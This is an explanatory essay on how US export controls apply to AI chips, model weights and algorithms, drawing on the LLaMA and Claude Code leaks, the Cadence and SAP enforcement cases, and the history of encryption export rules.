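# Export Controls on AI Algorithms and Models

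## How export controls work and what an AI system is made of

Export controls are laws that require a government licence before certain goods, software or knowledge go to a foreign country or a foreign person. Governments use them mainly to keep weapons, and the means of making them, away from rivals and terrorists. Officials designed these systems with machines, chemicals and blueprints in mind. The United States has since applied them to artificial intelligence, mostly by controlling the chips AI runs on and in a few cases by controlling the models themselves. American law has an unusually wide reach because it applies to American goods, and some foreign goods made with American tools, anywhere in the world.

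### Two American systems

Congress split export controls between two statutes. The Arms Export Control Act of 1976 puts weapons under the State Department, which keeps the United States Munitions List and runs the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA) covers dual-use items, meaning goods, software or knowledge with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) implements that act by running the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) and keeping the Commerce Control List. Treasury sanctions are a third body of law and target particular countries, companies and people, regardless of what they buy. A few agencies have narrower rules, such as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's rules for reactor equipment, and the EAR does not cover items that another agency controls exclusively.

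Fighter jets clearly fall under the State Department's export controls and laptop chips under the Commerce Department's, but many other items are harder to classify. *AI Export Controls* (Cremean, 2025) places AI built into a weapon, such as a sentry gun, under State's munitions controls, and leaves facial recognition, self-driving cars and chatbots to Commerce. The government can also move items from one department's list to the other's. In 2013, Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security created ten new entries on its own list for aircraft, gas turbine engines and related parts, software and technology that had been on the Munitions List.

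Which side a product falls on matters to the company because ECRA gives more weight to commerce. Before Commerce controls an "emerging" technology, the act requires it to consider how far other countries have developed it, how a control would affect development at home, and whether the control would limit the technology's spread abroad. Cremean gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which is used in both fertiliser and home-made bombs. Factories all over the world make it, so the possibility of misuse alone does not justify a strict control. Cremean expects many controls on AI software to be ineffective for similar reasons.

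### Commodities, software and technology

The EAR divide items into three kinds, defined in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, the glossary of the regulations. A commodity is any article, material or supply that is neither software nor technology. Software is one or more programs fixed in a tangible medium. Technology is the information necessary to develop, produce, use, maintain or repair an item, in any form, including a blueprint, a formula, a conversation, or what a visitor learns by looking at a machine.

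A computer-controlled milling machine is a commodity, the program that steers its cutting head is software, and the drawings and methods for building another machine are technology. Each can cross a border without the others, and each may need its own licence.

Controls on know-how are limited by the definition of "required" technology, which covers only what is peculiarly responsible for the controlled performance. The glossary illustrates this with an invented product that is controlled if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. Production methods A, B and C get a manufacturer to 399 megahertz, and adding methods D and E gets it to 400 or more, so only D and E are "required." This could be awkward for any control on AI know-how, since much of what an engineer needs to train a powerful model is also used to train a weak one.

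### The exporter's questions

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 732* takes an exporter through 29 steps, but they come down to a handful of facts: what the item is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. (A fifth fact, what else the customer does, matters mostly where an American might be supporting a weapons programme.)

The first question is whether the EAR cover an item at all. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734* applies them to everything located in the United States, everything of US origin wherever it is, and foreign-made goods with more than a set share of controlled US content. That share is 25 percent of the value for most destinations and 10 percent for a few, such as Iran; for some sensitive items any amount is enough. Published information and the results of open research are not covered. An item that is covered does not necessarily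 need a licence.

Each entry on the Commerce Control List has an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN. The first digit gives one of ten categories (3 for electronics, 4 for computers), and the letter after it gives the product group: A for equipment, B for test and production equipment, C for materials, D for software, and E for technology. An ECCN that begins with 4D therefore covers some kind of computer software. Anything under the EAR that has no entry is classified as EAR99. BIS can also put an item into a temporary series while it decides whether to give it a permanent entry.

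Whether an export needs a licence depends partly on where it is going. The item's entry on the control list gives the reasons for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks these up on the Country Chart, a grid of countries and reasons, where an X means that the export needs a licence. The exporter checks the country of final destination, even if the item passes through other countries on the way. BIS also sorts countries into groups, which many of its rules use. The most important for AI is Country Group D:5, which contains the countries under a US arms embargo, including China.

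*Who will receive it, and for what?* BIS publishes an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people. Sending them specified items requires a licence. Separate end-use rules cover nuclear, missile, chemical and biological weapons work and some military intelligence. These rules generally apply even to EAR99 items. An office computer that could go to most buyers without a licence may need one if the buyer designs missiles.

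If an export requires a licence, the exporter looks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission with conditions. Exceptions mostly apply to list-based requirements, and no exception overrides a denial order, which BIS uses to bar a person from exports. If no exception applies, the exporter must apply for a licence or give up the sale.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) November 2026 rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), combines nearly all of these tests. It covers one class of item, advanced chips, and requires a licence for five destinations where BIS sees a high risk of diversion: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It also requires a licence whenever the exporter knows that the chips will go into a data centre that supplies a significant volume of computing power to a company that is headquartered, or whose ultimate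 parent is headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country. The rule exempts one use, the commercial recommender systems of online shops and social media companies.

In that rule, BIS uses "Super Intelligence (SI)" chips to mean AI chips. President Trump signed Executive Order 14434 on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026). Dickey explains in *AI by any other name?* that the order borrows the existing statutory definition of AI, so the new term covers the same systems and agencies need not rewrite older regulations. Both terms therefore appear in current US documents. In *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, Giella (2026) reported in December that some agencies were still writing "AI". Outside government, "superintelligence" usually means a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability, but that meaning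 has no bearing on the scope of these rules.

### Reaching foreign factories and single companies

Two further tools matter a lot for AI. The first is the foreign direct product rule, a family of rules that extends the EAR to certain goods with no American parts. A chip made in Asia, for example, can fall under the EAR if the factory made it directly from specified US software or technology, or if the factory's essential equipment is itself a product of specified US technology. Testing machines count as essential equipment, and even an unfinished wafer counts as a product. Each version of the rule also sets a condition on the destination or the customer. The Entity List versions cover sales involving particular listed companies, and in the August 2026 text of the regulations they extend to foreign firms at least half owned by listed companies.

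The reach of American law here therefore depends on what equipment foreign factories use. This works well as long as foreign chipmakers cannot do without American equipment, but it also gives them a reason to look for substitutes.

The second tool is the is-informed letter. When BIS is worried about one transaction, it can tell a single company that it now needs a licence, without writing a general rule. The foreign direct product rules contain one version of this power. Only two named officials, or someone acting at their direction, may give the notice, and if they give it orally, a signed letter must follow within two working days. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Commerce usually sends these letters privately to makers of chips or chipmaking equipment about particular customers in China that may be involved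 in weapons of mass destruction, and a public restriction often follows.

The government can act quickly by letter, but outsiders cannot easily check what it does. In June 2026 it ordered the AI company Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States. The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security said ECRA was the most likely authority and called the breadth of the order unprecedented, because earlier letters had dealt with specific counterparties.

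### A machine tool from order to factory floor

The ordinary export control process is easiest to see with a physical product. Suppose a company in Ohio sells a computer-controlled milling machine to a maker of aircraft parts in India.

The Ohio company first has to classify the machine. It belongs to category 2, materials processing, and to the group for production equipment, so a listed model has an ECCN that begins 2B. The glossary includes several measures of precision for such machines. One of them, unidirectional positioning repeatability, is roughly how closely an axis returns to the same point when it approaches from the same side. Different engineers with the right instruments should get about the same number when they measure it. The company may classify the machine itself or ask BIS, which has a duty to answer, but a wrong classification does not remove the need for a licence.

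The company next checks the machine's destination, India, on the Country Chart and the buyer against the Entity List. It must also watch for what the Bureau of Industry and Security calls red flags. An order for a machine wired for 120 volts, in a country whose supply is 220, suggests that the machine will end up somewhere else. So does a buyer who turns down installation and testing included in the price, perhaps to keep the seller's technicians from seeing the site. A seller who notices a red flag must look into it, and may not tell its sales staff to avoid learning about the end use. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally rely on what the customer says.

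If BIS grants the licence, the exporter files an electronic declaration before the machine leaves. The declaration includes the ECCN, the licence number and a description identical to the one on the licence, and the filing system generally rejects inconsistent entries. A statement about the permitted destination goes on the invoice and on the bill of lading or air waybill. A customs officer can open the crate and compare the contents with the form. During the voyage, which takes weeks, US officials can still direct the carrier to unload the machine or bring it back.

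After delivery, the exporter keeps its records for five years, and BIS can send an officer to the plant to check that the machine is there. If it is missing, that is evidence of a possible violation. An honest buyer will usually still have the machine, since it weighs several tonnes and is hard to move secretly. The machine also has a serial number and needs spare parts and repairs, for which the buyer will probably return to the manufacturer.

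Goods are still smuggled, and small ones are harder to track than large ones. Cremean mentions that chips from refrigerators, washing machines and breast pumps can end up in weapons. But at each stage of the Ohio sale, somebody could check a physical fact, such as the precision of an axis, the voltage, the contents of a crate, the position of a ship or the presence of the machine on its foundation. There was also only one machine, and shipping it to India removed it from Ohio.

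### The parts of an AI system

Developers create a modern AI model by training it on a large number of chips. A training program repeatedly passes data through the model, measures how far the output is from the target, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. The final numbers are the model weights. The weights and the architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers combine, make up the working model. Running the model also takes chips, though usually far fewer than training it.

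Like the milling machine, the chips are commodities whose ECCNs depend on measurable performance. They are small and valuable, and a buyer in one country can rent out their use to someone in another, but a chip can only be in one place at a time. The US controls AI mainly by controlling these chips.

Training data are harder to classify. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 734*, information such as text, images and recordings is generally outside the EAR unless it meets the definition of technology. A collection of novels and web pages would therefore normally be uncontrolled, and much of it is published anyway. A private set of engineering drawings for a listed turbine would probably be technology, whether an engineer reads it or a model trains on it.

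Algorithms are the mathematical methods for adjusting a model's weights, arranging its layers, and spreading the work over thousands of chips. An unpublished method could count as technology if someone needs it to develop or produce a controlled item. Cremean points out that a few lines of training code can contain a mathematical idea that greatly improves performance, and that such short snippets are easy to steal. An employee could also memorize the idea and leave without taking a file.

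Source code is software in the form people write it. An AI developer has at least two bodies of source code, one for training models and one for running them. Much AI code is open source, meaning it is published for anyone to use.

The weights don't fit well into the old categories. A computer loads them as a file, which suggests software, and the surrounding program can do nothing useful without them. But a program is ordinarily a sequence of instructions, and weights are numbers on which instructions operate. One can also see them as information needed to use or further develop a model, which would make them technology. BIS classified them as technology in January 2025, in an entry it never enforced. The glossary also lists "models" among the forms that technology may take, although the word there presumably refers to engineering models.

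Who holds the weights may matter more in practice than their category. The developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download the weights, while the developer of a closed-weight model keeps them but could still send them abroad electronically. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2016) issued a rule clarifying how the EAR apply to software and technology transmitted or stored electronically, including through cloud computing.

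Most people use a hosted model and never hold its weights. The model runs on the provider's servers, and users send it questions and receive answers over the network. No chip, code or weights change hands, so what the provider sells looks more like a service than any of the three kinds of item. Whether foreign use of a hosted model counts as an export is disputed. But if the model gave a foreign engineer unpublished instructions for producing a listed missile part, those instructions could themselves be technology, however the law treats the model.

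## Why files are harder to hold back than weapons

Unlike the milling machine from Ohio, an AI model is a file, and many people doubt that export controls can work on files at all. Matthew Eitel raised the problem in an article for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) when the Biden administration was considering controls on AI models. Russia was still aiming its missiles with Western chips despite many controls on those chips. Eitel asked how governments could stop "software bits and bytes" if they could not stop physical products.

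Written out in full, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A copy of a file costs almost nothing, and the original stays where it was.
2. The copy crosses no checkpoint on its way abroad.
3. Nobody can recall the copies or count them.
4. One leak therefore supplies everyone who wants the file.
5. So an export control binds only the people who choose to obey it.

How much of this is true depends on the item. The table compares two physical goods with a short algorithm and the weights of a trillion-parameter model (parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights).

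| | Missile | Machine tool | Short algorithm | Trillion-parameter weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making another one | A factory and skilled labour | A factory and skilled labour | A few seconds | Minutes to a day, and a disk |
| Crossing a border | In a crate that customs can open | In a crate that customs can open | In an email or in someone's head | Over a network or on a drive in a bag |
| Recall and counting | Inspectors can count missiles and seize them | An inspector can find it on the factory floor | Impossible, even with a willing recipient | A recipient can delete a copy but cannot prove it was the last |
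| Who gains from one leak | One buyer | One factory | Anyone with the skill and chips to use it | Anyone with the servers to run it |

The missile column oversimplifies slightly, because a missile's drawings are also a file. American weapons rules have long covered such drawings as well as the hardware, so trying to control things that people can copy is not new. But somebody who steals the drawings still needs a factory, propellant and engineers who know what the drawings leave out. Model weights are unusual because the file is very nearly the finished product.

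### What a copy costs

The economist Danny Quah made the premise about copying precise in *Digital Goods and the New Economy* (2003), which defines a digital good as a string of 0s and 1s that has economic value, and separates two properties that people often confuse. A good is nonrival if one person's use does not make it less useful to anyone else. It is infinitely expansible if people can make as much of it as they like, as fast as they like, at no cost. A live opera is only nonrival, since two listeners can enjoy the same performance but nobody can make more copies of it, while a recording has both properties.

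Each property creates a different problem for export controls. Because a file is nonrival, a seller can send it abroad and still have it, and a thief can take a copy without removing the original. Quah points out that the first owner may not know that somebody else now has the good. An army, by contrast, can discover that a missile is missing by counting its stock. Because a file is expansible, the first foreign recipient can make copies for others.

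Quah also accepts that infinite expansibility is an idealization, since networks have limited bandwidth. The limit hardly matters for a song, but a large model takes longer to send. A trillion parameters at one byte each make a file of 1 terabyte, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A fast data-centre connection of 10 gigabits (10¹⁰ bits) a second moves that in about 13 minutes, and a good home connection of 100 megabits a second takes about 22 hours. Many developers store each parameter in two bytes, which doubles both times, and real transfers run somewhat below a line's full speed.

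The next table shows the same calculation for smaller files. One is the file that accidentally exposed the source code of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in March 2026, which PiunikaWeb (2026) put at roughly 60 megabytes. Another is the largest of the LLaMA models that leaked from Meta in 2023, with 65 billion parameters at two bytes each.

| File | Size | At 100 megabits a second | At 10 gigabits a second |
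|---|---|---|---|
| One page of plain text | 3 kilobytes | Under a thousandth of a second | A few millionths of a second |
| The Claude Code file | 60 megabytes | 5 seconds | A twentieth of a second |
| Largest LLaMA model | 130 gigabytes | 3 hours | Under 2 minutes |
| Trillion-parameter model | 1 terabyte | 22 hours | 13 minutes |

All of these costs are trivial compared with the cost of training a model or building a missile, so the premise about cost holds for every row. The times, however, differ by a factor of several hundred million. A security team can look for a terabyte leaving the building, but a page of text does not stand out in a company's ordinary traffic, and an engineer who has understood the idea on it does not need to send anything.

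### Recall, and the LLaMA leak

Inspecting the buyer's premises works for a milling machine but would be nearly useless for a file, because neither finding the file on the buyer's server nor watching the buyer delete it rules out copies elsewhere. Ideas are even harder to take back. Quah quotes an 1813 letter in which Thomas Jefferson observed that someone who receives an idea "cannot dispossess himself of it." Even an honest company that deleted a weights file on request could not make its engineers forget a training method.

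The standard example of a failed recall is LLaMA. Meta announced this family of four language models on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights to researchers it approved case by case. On 3 March somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*. The link led to a torrent, in which users send one another pieces of the file, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone even asked Meta on its GitHub page to add the torrent link. By 4 March a user had loaded the smallest model in about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, which a single high-end graphics card could supply, according to a post reproduced in gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023).

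Meta then tried copyright law. In *Legal issue(s)*, osanseviero told users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, that Meta had asked the site to take down a page as an unauthorized distribution. On 20 March, Meta's agents sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023) about a repository with a script that fetched the weights from another server. They said that most of the other users' copies of the repository infringed too, and GitHub applied the notice to all 403 repositories in the network. None of this affected the torrent or the files on people's disks.

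Three months later, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the leaders of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, & the Law (2023), wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the model was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight." They asked how many researchers Meta had approved and what it had done to track the model's distribution. Meta presumably knew how many researchers it had approved, but nobody could say how many people had the weights.

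The LLaMA leak did not test export controls, because no American rule required a licence for model weights in 2023 and Meta had wanted many outsiders to have them. Fortune (2023) reported that Meta would keep its open research practices after the leak, and in July 2023 the company released the next version, Llama 2, for anyone to download. A company trying hard to keep its weights secret would not have given them to a list of outside researchers. The case does show that takedown notices cannot undo a release, and a licensing rule would not have changed that.

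Anthropic tried to withdraw leaked code in 2026, with little success. Nolan (2026) reported on 31 March, in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, that the company had accidentally released the source code of Claude Code. The Hacker News (2026) counted nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines. Anthropic withdrew the faulty version, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories at its request. According to PiunikaWeb, these seem to have included copies of a repository that Anthropic had made public. Yet The Hacker News found the leaked code still on GitHub, where users had made 82,000 copies of it. The leak exposed the program around the model but not the model's weights.

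### Who gets a leaked file

A well-known source for the idea that one leak supplies everyone is *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, a paper on music and film piracy by Biddle, England and two other Microsoft researchers. It assumes that some fraction of users will be able to copy any widely distributed object, that users will copy what interests them, and that fast connections link them to one another. A publisher's copy protection then has to hold against every user, because a single successful copy can supply the rest. The paper's example is the scrambling system on DVDs. Code for defeating it spread across websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools.

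A short algorithm would also fit on a T-shirt. But Biddle and colleagues restrict their argument to objects that reach thousands or millions of practically anonymous users. They expressly exclude military and industrial secrets, and the weights of a closed model are secrets of that kind. LLaMA was in between, since Meta knew who its users were but had apparently approved enough of them that one passed the file on.

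A theft by one party also differs from a public leak because it would not supply everyone with the model. An intelligence service that stole the weights of a leading model would have good reasons to keep them from its own rivals, and would probably not release them publicly. The theft would still be serious, and if the thief were the country the control was aimed at, it might defeat the control's whole purpose.

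Biddle and colleagues also list what a file-sharing network needs, including a device in every home that can play the files. Homes had such devices for playing music, but not for running a trillion-parameter model. This difference supports the argument that large models are easier to control than songs.

### Why large models are easier to hold

A developer of a closed model needs the weights only on the machines that train and run it, and can limit access to a few people. Because the file is large, the developer can also slow theft by capping how fast data leaves the systems that hold the weights, which Anthropic said in May 2025 it had begun to do. At a cap of 10 megabits a second, for example, a terabyte would take more than nine days to get out, which gives the company time to notice. A cap would not stop an insider from copying the weights onto a portable drive. The later discussion of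 theft covers how well such defences hold against a capable state.

Running the model is also expensive. The chips have to hold the weights in fast memory, and an Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes of it. A terabyte model therefore needs at least 13 H100s just to hold the weights. Someone who downloads the file but doesn't have this hardware can't run the model.

I would not lean on this too heavily — the cost of running a given model tends to fall.

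A week after the LLaMA leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that let people run the models on ordinary computers. Developers can also round the weights more coarsely to save memory. At half a byte per parameter, a trillion-parameter model fits on seven H100s, usually with some loss of quality. A government or large company can easily buy or rent that much hardware unless someone stops it, and the American chip controls are meant to do that. Hardware costs mainly keep large models away from individuals and small groups.

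Models also become outdated quickly. When LLaMA leaked, CyberScoop called it the most powerful language model available to the public. Within five months Meta was giving away its successor, Llama 2. In April 2024 Zuckerberg said the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 was nearly as powerful as the largest Llama 2, which had 70 billion parameters and was nine months old. A rival who steals a model therefore gains only a brief advantage, and a control that delays the rival by a year may be worth having even if it eventually fails.

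A model's ageing helps when the aim is to stay ahead of China, because an old model in Chinese hands matters less each month. It does little to keep a dangerous ability away from terrorists, since a model that could help someone make a weapon can still do so after better models appear. Blumenthal and Hawley had a similar worry on a smaller scale. They feared that criminals would go on using LLaMA for fraud and malware, whereas the developer of a centralized model could update it in response to abuse.

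### Acting on companies

Governments can go after the companies that supply files instead of chasing the files themselves. These companies have offices, bank accounts, employees and email records. Biddle and colleagues describe this in music sharing, where lawyers quickly closed the early central servers, and corporations removed file-sharing machines from their networks because they generally respect the law and do not want to be sued. Two export cases better show how much this approach can achieve.

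In February 2015 the Commerce Department put China's National University of Defense Technology on the Entity List because the university had used American components in supercomputers that officials believed supported simulations of nuclear explosions. The same day, the export control officer at Cadence Design Systems, a San Jose company that sells chip design tools, emailed colleagues that sales to the university would now need licences. Cadence's Chinese subsidiary kept supplying the university under an alias, Central South CAD Center.

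Prosecutors counted at least 59 exports up to September 2020, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cadence Design Systems Agrees To Plead Guilty And Pay Over $140 Million*. Employees installed hardware on the campus, and university staff downloaded software from Cadence's portals. In May 2015, the head of sales in China told colleagues to write the university's name only in Chinese characters because the subject was too sensitive. Kharon, a research company, reported that the sales totaled $45.3 million.

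In July 2025, Cadence agreed to plead guilty to conspiracy, subject to a judge's approval. The criminal penalties were nearly $118 million and the civil penalties more than $95 million, but each agency credited part of what Cadence paid the other. *United States v. Cadence Design Systems, Inc* (2025), the U.S. Department of Justice's case page, put the total at more than $140.6 million. In September 2025, the page still described the plea as an agreement.

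SAP, a German maker of business software, settled in 2021. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *SAP Admits to Thousands of Illegal Exports of its Software Products*, the company and its partners released American software, upgrades and patches to users in Iran more than 20,000 times between 2010 and 2017. Most of the downloads went to 14 companies that SAP's partners in Turkey, the United Arab Emirates, Germany and Malaysia knew were Iranian fronts. Some senior executives knew that nobody was using location filters to block Iranian downloads, but the company did not fix this for years. SAP's cloud businesses also let about 2,360 people in Iran use services that ran in the United States.

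SAP reported itself and agreed to combined penalties of more than $8 million. The Justice Department did not prosecute, but its agreement with SAP required the company to give up $5.14 million of gains. OFAC, the Treasury office that enforces sanctions, classed the conduct as non-egregious. SAP spent over $27 million, far more than the penalties, on changes that included blocking access by location and deactivating thousands of cloud users in Iran.

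These cases count against two of the premises. SAP could have screened downloads from its own server, and later did, although a front company in Turkey can get past a filter that checks only location. Investigators could also count the copies that the two companies had distributed, but not any copies made from those. SAP could shut off an Iranian user's cloud account, but it had no control over software that Iranian companies had already downloaded.

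The cases also show that enforcement can be slow. Cadence's case was resolved more than ten years after the university went on the Entity List, and the fines brought no software back from China. The penalties were about three times the value of the sales. By that crude comparison, which ignores the cost of making the sales and the damage to a company's reputation, a company would still expect to come out ahead if it put its chance of getting caught below about a third. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* warns that controls on open models would be especially vulnerable to theft and to intermediaries, and both companies' customers used intermediaries.

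Still, Cadence and SAP both disobeyed the controls and were penalized. A control can therefore bind even those who don't choose to obey it, if they have something to lose in a place where the government can reach them. That includes SAP, a German software company with American servers, but probably not an anonymous poster on 4chan.

### Algorithms, closed weights and published weights

The argument is nearly right for algorithms. Copying an idea is free, no checkpoint can detect that an engineer knows it, and nobody can take it back. The main exception is the claim that one leak supplies everyone, because a training method is of little use to people who lack the chips and skill to apply it. The law can stop a company from selling its methods to a listed customer, but it is much less able to stop an engineer from taking them to a new job. Researchers abroad may also find the same idea on their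 own, without any leak.

Export controls have the best chance of working on closed weights. The weights are easy to copy, and nobody can recall a copy after it leaks. But the file is large, it has to leave through connections that its owner controls, and only a few companies hold the most capable models. A licence requirement can stop those companies from selling or sending the weights to a forbidden customer, which they already have strong commercial reasons to avoid. It can't by itself stop theft, so its value depends on how well the companies guard their servers.

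The argument that files are harder to hold back than weapons applies almost fully to published model weights. Anyone can copy the file from a public site, the developer cannot withdraw it, and a foreign user breaks no promise by keeping it. Only the cost of running a very large model limits who can use it. A government that wants to control such a model has to act before the developer uploads it, and whether the law allows that is a separate question about the freedom to publish.

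## Encryption software, the first long attempt to control code

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Until the late 1970s, it was used mostly by governments and armies, and in the early 1990s American law still listed encryption products as munitions. Within about ten years, the government went from requiring export licenses for nearly all strong encryption software to freeing most of it from control, so people can judge this attempt to control code from beginning to end. *From PGP to Mythos* (2026), an article published shortly after the June order on Anthropic's models, calls it the most conspicuous failure in the history of such controls. The controls failed at some of the government's aims more clearly than at others.

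### The 40-bit limit

The United States wanted to keep reading foreign communications. The Ninth Circuit's opinion in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) quotes a State Department official who warned that the spread of encryption would help foreign intelligence targets, such as terrorists and drug smugglers, hide information from the U.S. government.

An encryption key is a string of bits. An eavesdropper who knows the method can try every possible key until the message makes sense, and each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. Before 1996 the Munitions List covered products with keys longer than 40 bits, according to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*. The table shows how long it takes to try every key at a billion keys a second. On average, the eavesdropper finds the right key in half that time.

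| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all | Treatment under the US rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 trillion | 18 minutes | Outside the Munitions List before 1996 |
| 56 bits | 72 quadrillion | 2.3 years | Exportable in 1997 and 1998 if the maker promised to work on key recovery |
| 64 bits | 18 quintillion | 585 years | Free for mass-market products from January 2000, after a review |
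| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | About 10²² years | Exportable to private customers from January 2000, after a review |

Key length sets only an upper limit on security, since a badly written program can expose the message however long the key is. But it gave officials a number they could write into a rule.

### PGP and the printed book

In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), which let ordinary people encrypt their email so well that an interceptor could rarely read it. The program spread over the internet, and the US Customs Service opened a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had violated the arms export rules. Zimmermann responded by publishing PGP's source code as a printed book. The government later closed the investigation, so no court decided whether putting PGP on the internet had been an illegal export.

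The book exposed an odd legal boundary between printed and electronic code. The Bureau of Export Administration (now BIS) later wrote this boundary into the regulations in *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996). Under that rule, the EAR covered encryption source code on a diskette or CD-ROM but not the same code in a printed book. Anyone abroad who bought the book could scan or type in the pages and compile the program. The bureau recognized this problem and reserved the option of controlling printed code that a machine could easily scan.

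### The move to the Commerce Department

President Clinton moved nonmilitary encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. His memorandum, printed in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States* (1996), cited the growing use of encryption to protect private data and the importance of the market to the American economy.

Under the new regime, exporters still needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and the usual exemption for publicly available software did not apply to encryption. Posting encryption code on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the person posting it took precautions against foreign downloads.

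The order itself, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), also declared that the government controlled encryption software because of what it did, not because of any information it contained, so officials were not to treat it as "technology." This wording was presumably meant to avoid the rules and constitutional arguments that protect information. In January 2025, BIS made the opposite choice for model weights and treated them as technology.

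The government also tried to use export rules to change what companies built. The December 1996 rule let companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they committed to building key recovery products, which let officials with legal authority read a user's messages without the user's cooperation or knowledge. A manufacturer had to submit a business plan with milestones and renew its permission every six months. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could get through a one-time review in seven days.

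### Counting what foreigners could already buy

Foreign availability means that suppliers not bound by the control offer a comparable item. If a buyer in Germany can get an equally good product from a Swiss company, an American company that is refused a licence loses the sale, and the buyer may be unaffected. This objection to a control succeeds only if the foreign product is about as good and buyers can get it in the quantities they want.

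Export law normally let companies raise this objection, but Clinton's order set those provisions aside for encryption. He concluded that exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and that the government could not debate the facts in public or in court without revealing secrets. The Secretary of Commerce could consider foreign products but did not have to. In Congress, supporters of the PROTECT Act of 1999 wanted to reverse this. One told a Senate hearing that the bill would allow exports of strong encryption whenever foreign products offered the same strength. The Senate Commerce Committee approved the bill, but it went no further, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

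That June, Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues (1999) published the best-known count of foreign products, *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products*. They found 805 products from 35 countries, up from 656 from 29 countries in December 1997. To find them, they posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists, went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, and searched the web. Americans for Computer Privacy, a group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the work, and Balenson worked for the research arm of a security company.

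The total includes many weak or middling products. Hoffman and colleagues identified at least 167, about a fifth, that used one of five strong methods with keys longer than 56 bits. Some of the growth came from better searching. Mexico's count, for example, rose from one to six because the team discovered a single company with five products. The team judged foreign and American products comparable in quality on average, based on those that Balenson's employer had bought or downloaded over the years.

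Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016), in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, repeated the exercise during a later dispute over whether governments should require back doors in encryption. They asked readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter to suggest products. The suggestions, with corrections, gave a list of about 600, and they then searched Wikipedia, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub for more. The final list had 865 products from 55 countries, including 546 from outside the United States. Of the foreign products, 44 percent were free and 34 percent were open source.

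They also described "jurisdictional agility", the ability of software projects and companies to move between countries. After the anonymous developers of the disk encryption program TrueCrypt stopped work in 2014, others continued it as separate projects in France, Germany and Tanzania. Silent Circle, a company that sold encrypted communications, moved its headquarters from the United States to Switzerland. The ability to move weakens controls that bind suppliers by nationality.

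The drop from 805 to 546 does not mean that foreigners had less encryption in 2016. Schneier and colleagues described both numbers as lower bounds, the two teams searched in different ways, and very few products appear in both surveys. The 2016 team also judged quality from marketing material, which is weak evidence of how good a security product is.

More important, a count of products leaves out how many people used each one. A browser with 50 million users counts the same as a program somebody wrote over a weekend. A count also can't show what would have happened without the controls. Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey had shown the controls "did nothing" to reduce the availability of encryption around the world, but the survey could not measure this. It did establish that a foreign customer looking for strong encryption in 1999 could find a good deal of it.

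### The liberalization of 2000 and what remains

The White House announced a new policy in September 1999, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) put it into force on 14 January 2000. Companies could export encryption of any key length to private customers almost anywhere after a technical review. If the bureau raised no objection within 30 days of a complete request, they could ship. They could also export retail products to foreign governments, but still needed a licence to export other products to them. Exports to seven countries that the US government regarded as supporters of terrorism remained banned.

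The rules were least strict for public source code. A programmer who emailed the bureau the web address or a copy could post the code without review. Posting it where anyone could download it did not count as knowingly exporting it to a forbidden country.

The government loosened the rules further over the next two decades. In October 2000 it dropped the waiting period and the special treatment of government customers for exports to the European Union and eight other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) then let companies sell mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, again after a 30-day review. Since March 2021, most people who publish encryption source code have not had to send the email (Goodwin, *Spring Cleaning*, 2021).

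The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items*, the section of the EAR now in force, still requires a licence for every country except Canada and still repeats Clinton's statement about function and information, but a standing exception covers most products. Public source code is outside the EAR, though if it uses "non-standard cryptography," the publisher must email BIS and a second official address with the code or its location. Publishing code for a standard cipher requires no such email. *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements* explains that "non-standard cryptography" covers, broadly, secret or proprietary methods that no recognized standards body has approved and nobody has otherwise published.

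The Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance page, *Encryption items not subject to the EAR*, describes the email as a general requirement for public source code, which does not match the regulation. The page also warns that a product does not become public just because it contains open-source code, so a company that builds a closed product on an open-source encryption library still has to classify that product.

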